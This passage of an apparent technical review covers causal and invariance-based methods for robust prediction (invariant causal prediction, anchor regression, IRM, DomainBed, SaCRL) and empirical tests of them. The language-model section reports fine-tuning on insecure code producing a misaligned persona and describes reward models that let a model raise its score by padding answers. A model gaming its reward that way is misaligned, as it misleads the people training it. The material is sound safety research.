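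The argument for causal parents is particularly strong when people react to the model. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. A driver who wants a lower premium can buy a car in a different colour, which changes the prediction but not the risk. If the insurer uses only the safety features, the driver has to make the car safer to get the discount.

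### A worked example

An example with two features shows how much the causal rule can gain or lose. Let $X_1$ and $e$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y=X_1+e,\qquad X_2=cY+n$$

where the noise $n$ has variance 0.25 and is independent of the rest. $X_1$ is a cause of the outcome $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect, such as a symptom. The number $c$ measures how strongly the symptom responds, and it can differ between hospitals.

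At a hospital where $c=1$, the best linear rule is $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$. Its expected squared error is 0.2, while the causal rule, which predicts $X_1$, has an error of 1. The symptom is much more informative than the cause because it also reflects $e$, the part of the outcome that $X_1$ leaves unexplained. At other hospitals the error of the full rule is

$$0.64(1-c)^2+(1-0.8c)^2+0.16$$

| Strength of the symptom, $c$ | Error of the full rule | Error of the causal rule |
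|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1 |
| −1 | 5.96 | 1 |

The full rule is better when $c$ is between about 0.32 and 1.93. The symptom can lose half its strength and still be worth using, but if it vanishes or reverses, the causal rule is much safer. The theorem is only about the worst case, so by its standard the causal rule is better even if a reversal is extremely unlikely.

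Either rule can have the lower average error. If $c$ varies between hospitals with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $s$, the full rule's average error is $0.2+1.28s^2$, which stays below 1 until $s$ reaches about 0.79. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied a model with the same structure, in which the developer trains one rule on pooled data from several environments. They proved that if the symptom's strength averages zero across environments, the pooled rule is never better on average than the causal one. If the average is not zero, the causal rule is guaranteed to do better on average only when the strength varies enough.

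### Finding the causes from data

Peters and colleagues developed invariant causal prediction to find causes when nobody knows the graph. It relies on the fact that the outcome's relation to its full set of parents is the same in every environment, provided nothing intervenes on the outcome itself. The method has four steps:

1. Collect data from at least two environments, such as two hospitals.
2. For every possible subset of the features, including the empty set, fit a regression of the outcome on that subset.
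3. Test whether the relation is the same in every environment. In a fast version of the test, the developer fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. Reject the subset if they clearly differ.
4. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that survived.

Suppose the worked example describes hospital A, where $c=1$. At hospital B, $c=0.5$ and $X_1$ has a variance of 4. With unlimited data, the best rules and their errors would be as follows.

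| Features used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Predict 0 (error 2) | Predict 0 (error 5) | No |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ (error 1) | $X_1$ (error 1) | Yes |
| $X_2$ | $0.89X_2$ (error 0.22) | $1.67X_2$ (error 0.83) | No |
| Both | $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$ (error 0.2) | $0.5X_1+X_2$ (error 0.5) | No |

Only $X_1$ survives, so the method correctly identifies the cause.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5 per cent of the time, the method guarantees with at least 95 per cent probability that every feature in the result is a true parent. This is because the true set of parents passes its test at least 95 per cent of the time, and when it does, step 4 keeps no feature outside that set. The developer needs to know that nothing intervened on the outcome, but not what differs between the environments. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden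 confounder affects the outcome.

The method avoids false causes by leaving out any feature whose causal role is uncertain. If $X_1$ had the same variance at both hospitals, the outcome would have the same distribution at both. The empty set would then not be rejected, and the method would return no causes. It also returns no causes when there is only one environment. Kostin and colleagues note that in practice the result is often empty or contains very few of the parents, for instance because the environments are too similar.

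A developer with records from only one hospital can create environments by splitting the records on a variable that the outcome can't affect, such as the year of admission. The guarantee still holds, though the split may not reveal any causes.

For prediction, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prefer the surviving subset with the lowest error on held-out data. That subset can include useful symptoms, but choosing it can also be dangerous. If hospital B differed from A only in the variance of $X_1$, the subset with both features would also survive, and the developer would choose it because its error is 0.2 instead of 1. The model would then fail at a third hospital where $c$ was −1, because invariance across the training hospitals rules out only patterns that varied among them.

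The search also requires a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that merely deciding whether a non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Images present a further problem because individual pixels aren't meaningful causes or effects. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation therefore try to learn stable features instead of selecting them from a list.

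### Choosing causes by expert knowledge

A developer can also ask people who know the subject. For a study of 16 prediction tasks, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and sorted features into groups according to how confident they could be:

- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
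- Arguably causal: the feature is causal, or it affects the outcome but the outcome may also affect it, or an effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain.
- Anti-causal: the outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

Of the 25 features in a task about diagnosed diabetes, only four met the strict test: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal because, although it raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal. Having health insurance was also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

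The arguably causal group contained 17 features, including the four strict ones, so the choice of standard matters a lot. The strict group probably leaves out real parents, which violates the first assumption of the theorem, and the wider one may admit effects of the disease. (In Nastl and Hardt's tests, neither group led to better accuracy in new places than using every feature.)

Experts can be wrong about simpler systems too. Kühne and colleagues worked with a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps and sensors. Its builders had published part of its causal graph. The data contradicted the graph a reader might naturally draw from this information, perhaps because background light affected several sensors at once.

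### Anchor regression

The causal rule protects against unlimited changes to the features, but most real changes are limited. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) propose a compromise between the causal rule and ordinary regression. It uses an anchor, which is a variable, such as the hospital, that makes the training data vary but is not affected by any of the other variables. The developer needs to know the anchor only during training.

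For a linear rule $X^{\top}b$ with prediction error $r=Y-X^{\top}b$, anchor regression minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-P_Ar)^2]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(P_Ar)^2]$$

where $P_Ar$ is the part of the error that the anchor predicts. If the anchor is the hospital, this is the average error at each hospital, and $r-P_Ar$ is the variation among patients within a hospital. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises rules that predict systematically too high at one hospital and too low at another. Under some further conditions, such as that the anchor affects the outcome only through the features, the rule approaches the causal one as $\gamma$ grows.

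Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this formula equals the worst-case expected squared error over a set of bounded shifts. A shift adds a fixed amount to some variables in the directions the anchor moved them during training, and $\gamma$ limits the size of the shift.

In their main example, the anchor $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $H$ is a hidden confounder, and

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$$

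where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal rule predicts $X$. Ordinary regression predicts about $1.67X$, because a high $X$ is also a sign of a high $H$. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ predicts about $1.29X$. Replacing $A$ with a fixed shift $v$ gives these expected squared errors:

| Shift in $X$ | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
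| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

With $\gamma=5$, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error of any linear rule for shifts of up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ in either direction. It remains better than the causal rule for shifts of up to about 3.5.

The causal rule's guarantee covers only interventions on the features, so it does not hold when a shift affects a hidden confounder. In the same equations, if $H$ rather than $X$ shifts by $t$, the causal rule's error is $5+4t^2$ and that of ordinary regression is about $3.2+1.8t^2$. The causal rule is then worse for every shift, because it does not use the information $X$ gives about $H$.

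Anchor regression is a safety reserve by the engineering definition. The rule still relies on the association created by the hidden confounder, but less heavily, and the developer has to choose how large a shift to prepare for. Its guarantee also doesn't cover a symptom whose response to the disease changes, like $X_2$ in the worked example, because such a change is not a fixed addition. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) nevertheless applies the method to data from 400,000 patients.

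### Deleting a column does not delete its information

One objection is that a model can reconstruct a forbidden variable from the ones it is allowed to use, as with asthma and wheezing. In *Predictive Modeling of Customer Repayment for Sustainable Pay-As-You-Go Solar Power*, Gerard, Rao and colleagues studied customers in Indian villages with severe power cuts who paid for solar power in instalments. This is the loan project in which an applicant's caste could be inferred from their surname.

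Many other kinds of data could stand in for a surname. According to DataKind's *Simpa Networks*, the solar company later built an app that photographs customers' homes and records their location. If people of different castes live in different parts of a village, a model could learn much the same pattern from location. Income can also indicate caste. The India Forum (2026) reports that professionals from the Scheduled Castes, the official name for groups once treated as untouchable, earn about 25 per cent less in India's IT sector than colleagues with similar qualifications and jobs. A credit model trained on such incomes would rate them as riskier borrowers even without using their names.

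Deleting a feature can leave nearly all of the hazard in place if a close copy of that feature remains. In the worked example, suppose that the developer deletes the symptom $X_2$ but keeps a third feature, which is $X_2$ with a little extra noise (variance 0.05). After retraining, the error at the first hospital rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, and the error at a hospital where $c=-1$ falls only from 5.96 to 5.67.

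Causal selection addresses this problem by starting from an empty list and admitting only the outcome's causal parents, rather than deleting a few suspect columns. The noisy copy would therefore be excluded along with the symptom, and so would location, unless it directly affects repayment. The causal rule remains stable even though the parents may be correlated with an excluded variable, because the rule depends only on how the parents affect the outcome. However, wrongly admitting even one effect as a cause could bring the problem back.

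The reply works for robustness but not for fairness. Income affects whether people can repay a loan, so causal selection would keep it, along with the effects of past discrimination on income. The model might predict repayment reliably in every district and still turn down more applicants from lower castes. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a safety margin on each group's accuracy, but this is a safety reserve and has to be added separately from causal selection.

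### When the best evidence is a symptom

A more serious objection is that diagnosis reasons from effects to causes. Cloudy patches on an X-ray are an effect of pneumonia, and so is a fever. A model restricted to the causes of pneumonia could use a patient's age or exposure to infection but would have to ignore the X-ray. No hospital would want such a model, even if its errors were stable. The objection is weaker when the model predicts a future outcome, such as loan repayment, because most of the available facts can't be effects of something that hasn't happened yet.

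Defenders of the causal approach can reply that stability doesn't require excluding every effect. In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, a model can safely use a symptom that responds to the disease in the same way in both populations along with the causes, and this may make its predictions much better. Kühne and colleagues use a set called the stable blanket, which contains the parents, the effects that no intervention changes, and the other parents of those effects. It leaves out any effect that an intervention changes directly and everything downstream of that effect. They prove that in every environment the permitted interventions can produce, the best rule based on the stable blanket is at least as accurate as the best rule based on the parents.

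Even a symptom that does change may be worth keeping. One of Kühne and colleagues' examples can be read as a test for a disease that has no known causes and affects half of all patients. The test is perfect in one mode and wrong with probability $p$ in the other, and the mode used can vary from place to place. The stable blanket is empty, so its rule gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of disease, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A rule that predicts $1-p$ after a positive test and $p$ after a negative one has an error of at most $p(1-p)$ everywhere. If $p$ is 0.1, that is 0.09, so the test is worth using even where it is least reliable. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, also found that using all of the stable information does not always give the best worst-case result.

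The developer of a diagnostic model should ask whether each feature's response to the disease could change, and by how much. A metal token on an X-ray is a poor choice of feature because hospitals can change it at will. Cloudy patches are a much better choice because infected lungs look similar everywhere, although scanners affect how clearly the patches show. If the developer can label some cases at the new hospital, they can help decide between candidate sets of features. Kostin and colleagues show that the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates, so a few are enough when the wrong choice would add a lot of error.

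Allowing symptoms as features makes causal selection practical for diagnosis but weakens its main attraction. A model built only on causal parents is protected against any change in the features, including changes nobody foresaw. If the model also uses symptoms, someone has to predict which of them will stay reliable.

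## Learning stable features when the causes are not listed as variables

Images and text do not come with a list of variables from which a developer could choose causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that causation holds between the photographed objects, not between the pixels, and proposes a way to learn stable features from the data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

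Developers usually shuffle their training examples, which destroys evidence of how the data differ between sources. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, and 90 per cent in photographs from another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but after shuffling only the average remains. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the data from each source, or "environment", separate.

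Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w\text{ minimises }R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\text{ over all }\bar w,\text{ for every }e$$

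Here $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. For common loss functions, the condition means that the expected outcome given the features is the same in every environment. A representation that includes the grass should violate this condition, because the best weight on grass differs between the two countries.

This problem is hard to solve, since each environment adds an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and penalises the model if a slightly different multiplier would do better in some environment:

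$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the earlier two-hospital example of invariant causal prediction, the symptom $X_2$ responds to the outcome with strength 1 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B, and the cause $X_1$ has variance 1 at A and 4 at B. The best rule at A, $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$, has no penalty there. At B its slope is −2.08, because multiplying the predictions by about 1.6 would reduce the error, so the penalty is 4.3. The causal rule, which predicts $X_1$, has no penalty at either hospital.

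### The coloured-digits test

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random in a quarter of cases, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

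| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The network trained with ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing in the test. The network trained with IRM did nearly as well as the one trained without colour, although nobody had specified which feature to ignore. Inherently safe design needs this ability to exclude a hazard that the developer has not identified.

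Later work showed that the result depended heavily on the set-up. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes variants of the test in which the practical penalty fails, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

### Stable at two hospitals, unstable at the third

Arjovsky and colleagues link invariance to causation through the result that a rule uses only the outcome's causal parents if it is invariant across all possible environments, including every intervention that leaves the outcome's own mechanism intact. But the developer sees only a few environments, and a rule can be invariant across those without being causal.

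In the two-hospital example, the causal rule and the rule $0.90X_1+0.26X_2$ (with rounded weights) both have no penalty at either hospital. If the variables are normally distributed, patients with the same score under the second rule have the same expected outcome at both hospitals, so the score is invariant in IRM's sense. The second rule's error is 0.59 at A and 0.78 at B, compared with 1 at each for the causal rule, so it does better on IRM's objective. But because it uses the symptom, its error is 1.72 at a hospital like A with the symptom's response reversed, while the causal rule's error is still 1.

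The rule passes because the difference in the cause's variance happens to offset the difference in the symptom's strength. It would normally fail on data from a third hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that enough varied environments rule out such coincidences for linear models, though their theorem requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. In their experiments, two environments were often enough.

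Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a standard model of classification. In this model, each image combines stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with unstable ones, whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the image is a linear mixture of these features, IRM is guaranteed to find the stable ones only if there are more training environments than unstable features. With 100 unstable features, a developer would need data from at least 101 hospitals for this guarantee, whereas Zech and colleagues had data from three hospital systems.

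The proof combines unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose an X-ray contains two unstable cues, the brightness of the metal token and the contrast of the scanner, with equal random variation. At hospital A, pneumonia shifts the first cue by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. At hospital B, the shifts are 0.2 and 0.8. Neither cue is stable, but their sum shifts by 1 at both hospitals, so the best weight on the sum is the same at both. Adding the sum to the stable features lowers the training loss without any penalty, so IRM includes it. At a third hospital where both links reverse, pneumonia lowers the sum, but the model still treats a high sum as a sign of pneumonia.

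Several later methods impose stricter conditions than IRM, for instance by penalising differences in loss between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that these methods fail in the same way. In the example, the distribution of the sum among patients with pneumonia is the same at both hospitals, as is its distribution among patients without pneumonia, so the loss is the same too.

For images that are not linear mixtures, the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model with two modes:

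1. They draw a ball around the typical values of the unstable features in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's data.
2. Inside the balls, the model uses only the stable features.
3. Outside the balls, it uses all the features, as ERM would.

The model's penalty is tiny because hardly any training data lie outside the balls. But if the new hospital differs enough, nearly all of its images lie outside them, and the model behaves like one trained with ERM. If the unstable links have also reversed strongly enough, the model gets almost every case there wrong. This proves that a low penalty does not guarantee stability, but not that ordinary training would find such a contrived model.

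### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four creators, soon tested it in a tougher comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets for testing models on environments absent from their training data. The two researchers trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, using the same architectures and tuning effort for each.

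None of the methods beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. The comparison also showed how much IRM's success with coloured digits depended on how the researchers chose settings such as $\lambda$:

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ERM | Coloured digits: IRM | All datasets: ERM | All datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
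| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The figures for coloured digits are averages over three tests, each with a different environment left out. IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers could check its accuracy in the test environment. Without data from that environment, a developer who picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the data available will tend to pick one that makes the model use colour.

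DomainBed was an imperfect test of IRM. In most of its datasets, the environments differ in style, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, while the objects keep the same labels. Only the coloured digits had a feature whose link to the label was known to reverse, so IRM had little to gain elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also gave ERM a larger network and more varied training images than earlier researchers had. For example, they randomly altered the images' colours, which discourages a network from relying on colour. Where a developer knows which feature is suspect, randomly altering it is a simpler remedy than IRM.

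Five years later, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) still found in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods of this kind did not consistently beat ERM. The exception was ensembling, in which developers combine several models or average a network's weights from different stages of training. Vuong and colleagues argue that the older methods are designed to meet conditions that would guarantee success but that nobody can check with only a few environments. As a result, these methods may discard information that any successful model needs.

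Pneumonia, for example, was far more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays than in the NIH's, so a model that detected it perfectly would flag a much larger share of patients at Mount Sinai. That is impossible if the model's features follow the same distribution at both hospitals, as some methods force them to. On this account, ensembles do better because several models together preserve more of the useful information.

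### Recovering the hidden causes

Causal representation learning is more ambitious than IRM. It tries to recover the variables behind the pixels, such as the severity of an infection or the brightness of a scanner, and often the causal relations between them. A developer could then apply causal selection to the recovered variables.

Without further assumptions, this is impossible. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, explain that a representation can be rewritten in other coordinates without changing any prediction. If $h$ is the representation, $g$ the classifier and $\phi$ any invertible transformation, then

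$$g(h(x))=\tilde g(\tilde h(x)),\qquad \tilde h=\phi\circ h,\quad \tilde g=g\circ\phi^{-1}$$

Suppose the true variables are severity $u_1$ and brightness $u_2$. A network could equally well store their sum and their difference, since either pair determines the other. Raising the sum by 2 while holding the difference fixed raises both severity and brightness by 1, so neither stored number corresponds to a cause that a developer could keep or exclude. Requiring the stored numbers to be statistically independent doesn't always rule out this mixing, because if severity and brightness are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are their sum and difference.

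Researchers therefore have to add information. For a concept bottleneck, people supply it by labeling the concepts. Other methods rely on differences between environments and on assumptions about what causes those differences.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to assume less. Earlier methods require the developer to know the causal structure in advance, and different structures call for different kinds of stability. Their method, SaCRL, assumes that one of three structures holds but learns which one from the data:

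| Structure | What should be stable |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms | The distribution of the features among cases with the same outcome |
| Confounded descendant: some features cause the outcome, and a hidden confounder affects them | The distribution of the outcome among cases with the same features (IRM's assumption is similar) |
| Confounded outcome: a hidden confounder affects the outcome and also some features | The overall distribution of the features |

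During training, SaCRL measures $V_k$, how badly the representation violates the kind of stability associated with structure $k$. It gives each violation a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta V_k}$, and the penalty applies mainly to the violation with the highest weight. If the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, the weights are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.28 when $\beta=1$, but 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero when $\beta=50$. Raising $\beta$ gradually keeps the method from settling on one structure too early. The idea is that a useful representation can satisfy the right kind of stability, while the wrong kinds would make it discard useful information. The environments must also differ enough to tell the structures apart.

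With 5,000 examples of artificial data generated from the three structures, SaCRL identified the right structure in at least 95 per cent of runs. On data simulated from published causal graphs, it did so in 75 to 95 per cent.

The results on images are less convincing. SaCRL scored 45.2 per cent on a version of the coloured-digits test, where random guessing would score 50. ERM scored 27.2 and IRM 21.3, though IRM had scored 66.9 in the original experiment. On three DomainBed datasets, SaCRL beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.4 points with a pretrained network whose weights stayed fixed. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network on one test, SaCRL scored 95.0 per cent and ERM 95.1. They also chose the strength of SaCRL's penalty by its accuracy in the test environment, and DomainBed had shown that this way of choosing was decisive for IRM.

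On PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, statistical tests rejected all three kinds of stability. The structure that SaCRL selected also changed depending on which style was left out of training. Behnam and Wang take this as a sign that the method responds to the data, and they describe its choice as the closest of the three structures. Given these results, the choice doesn't establish what causes what.

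### Stability and causal effect

Cheng and Li object to the whole strategy of searching for invariance. A feature can be stable because every training environment shares the same equipment or image processing, even though it has nothing to do with the label. They therefore divide the representation into segments and test what each one does:

1. Replace the segment with the same segment from another image. If a correct prediction becomes wrong, the segment was necessary.
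2. Keep the segment and replace all the others. If the prediction stays correct, the segment was sufficient.
3. Score every segment by its worst results across the training environments, keep the few best, and train a new classifier on them.

They trained networks on handwritten digits that were clean, noisy, blurred or low in contrast, and tested them on digits that were rotated, inverted, thickened or thinned. Their method averaged 87.4 per cent accuracy when they kept three segments, compared with 72.2 for IRM and 57.9 for ERM. On PACS, where they trained on two styles and tested on the other two, it averaged 91.4 per cent, compared with 83.5 for ERM.

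These are large gains, but the test measures a segment's effect on the model's prediction, not its effect on the outcome. Suppose every training hospital placed the metal token differently on seriously ill patients than on others. A segment that recorded the token's position could be necessary and sufficient for the model's correct answers, and the method would keep it. So the method still needs training environments across which spurious features vary. Cheng and Li's theorem excludes the token case by assuming that they do, and that the segments already separate spurious features from causal ones.

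### Language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, study what else the model learns from that data. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but not when the same code was presented as having an educational purpose. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the original examples taught the model both the task and a malicious persona.

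Their method, GRASP, requires neither separate environments nor labels for the unwanted trait. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Find the simplest pattern that accounts for as much of the change as possible. This is a matrix $uv^\top$ built from two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, each of length 1.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again. At every step, remove the part of the gradient $G$, the direction of the next update, that lies along the pattern:

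$$G\leftarrow G-\langle G,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the results. For example, if $uv^\top$ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the step sets the top left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The model keeps what it had already learned along the pattern but gains almost no new reliance on it.

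The method assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and that the task is varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. The trait must also have a stronger effect than the task. If the task is simple and uniform, the main pattern could be the task, and GRASP would block what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the developer inspect the pattern and judge whether to remove it, so someone must still recognise the hazard.

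In the first of three experiments, they fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters to write insecure code, then asked it eight general questions 100 times each. The insecure code stands in for any task a developer might want to teach. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, or 4.0 per cent if incoherent answers are excluded. With GRASP, no answers were misaligned, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3 per cent of tests, compared with 93.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. A version that located the persona from labelled answers worked at first, but after a second pass through the data 9.8 per cent of answers were misaligned. The result for GRASP is impressive, though eight questions cover few of the ways a model can misbehave.

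The second experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice. GRASP cut the share of coherent but misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent, without changing how closely the model followed the training examples on medical questions.

The third used real posts about personal finance from Reddit, 70 per cent of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6 to 47.3 per cent, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 39.7. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model had scored 1.69, so the developer would have done better not to use this dataset.

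Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are a harder case for methods based on invariance. Suppose people who compare answers tend to prefer longer ones, because longer answers are usually more complete. A reward model may then learn to give longer answers higher scores. Even if length is linked to quality for every group of raters, the link can stop holding once the language model is trained on those scores, because it can raise its score by padding its answers. Comparing groups of raters would not reveal this problem, since the training itself creates the environment in which length stops being a sign of quality.

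## Whether causal variables make predictions more robust in practice

In theory, a model built on an outcome's causal parents has the lowest possible error under the worst change to its features, but it may not be more accurate than other models in a real new hospital or state. Nastl and Hardt tested this on data about people and found that models given every available feature did better than models restricted to causes, in both familiar and new environments.

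### A test on sixteen tasks

The tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In the diabetes task, for example, a model had to predict who had been diagnosed, and the environments were racial groups. The number of features ranged from 7, in a task about lead exposure in children, to 7,491, in two tasks about intensive care. Only five of the features in the intensive care tasks met the strict standard for a cause.

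For each task, Nastl and Hardt did the following:

1. They prepared separate sets containing all the features, the strict causes, the arguable causes and, in five tasks, the anti-causal features.
2. They set some environments aside and trained only on the others.
3. They trained many kinds of model on each set, including boosted trees, neural networks designed for tables, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Each method got 50 attempts at finding good settings.
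4. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, as a developer without data from the new environment would have to.
5. They measured the chosen models' accuracy in the training environments and in the new ones.

This took about 42,000 trained models, plus 468,000 more to check the results.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
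| Arguable causes did at least as well as strict causes, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Models with strict causes often did little more than give the most common answer | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment with all features than with strict causes | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causes raised accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |

Surprisingly, anti-causal features still helped when combined with the causes. Alone, they predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

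Methods designed to find stable relations did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them, IRM and four similar methods never beat an ordinary model trained on the arguable causes. Invariant causal prediction selected any causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it. Another algorithm for finding causes classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

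Nastl and Hardt also checked whether they had misclassified some features. They removed strict causes one at a time, added features to the arguable causes one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Only one task produced sets that clearly outperformed using all features. That task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, and the successful sets all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is obviously a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support selecting causal features.

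### What the result challenges

Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but think data of this kind are unlikely to meet its assumptions. They argue that it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to hold everywhere. For instance, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

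The diabetes task shows one assumption failing. Its four strict causes, such as education and past smoking, leave out diet, weight and much else that affects the disease. Those four facts would seldom put a person's probability of diabetes above one half, so a model that aims for accuracy will answer "no diabetes" for nearly everyone. If diabetes is more common in the new group, at 17 per cent instead of 12, the accuracy of that answer drops from 88 to 83 per cent. With all the parents in the model, the change in the disease rate would show up as a change in the features, and the model could respond to it. (The main finding also held for balanced accuracy, which gives the common and the rare answer equal weight.)

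Much of the evidence against causal selection is therefore evidence against leaving out most of the causes. The wider set did far better. In 15 of the 16 tasks, its loss of accuracy in the new environment was indistinguishable from that of the full set. A developer who used every plausible cause would have lost little compared with using all the variables, but would have gained no robustness.

The tasks also contained few hazards for causal selection to remove. Eleven of the 16 had no feature that the researchers considered clearly anti-causal, and none had anything like a metal token on an X-ray. Nastl and Hardt suggest why using all features might work best in such data. If a new state has the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome, then the best possible classifier in one state is also the best in the other.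 Boosted trees often come close to that classifier, and leaving out features only moves them further from it.

### When a hidden confounder shifts

Reddy and colleagues have a different explanation, in which the relation between features and outcome does change because the distribution of hidden confounders differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and the outcome being predicted, whether a household receives food stamps, but the data do not record the policy. A feature that has no effect on the outcome can then improve predictions by serving as a proxy for the missing confounder.

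Suppose a model predicts exam scores from hours of study at several schools, and nobody has recorded how difficult each school's course is. Harder courses make students study more but also lower their scores. Within any school, an extra hour of study adds 5 points.

| School | Average hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 30 |

In a regression on the pooled data, studying would appear to lower scores by about 2.3 points an hour if hours have a variance of 1 within each school. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

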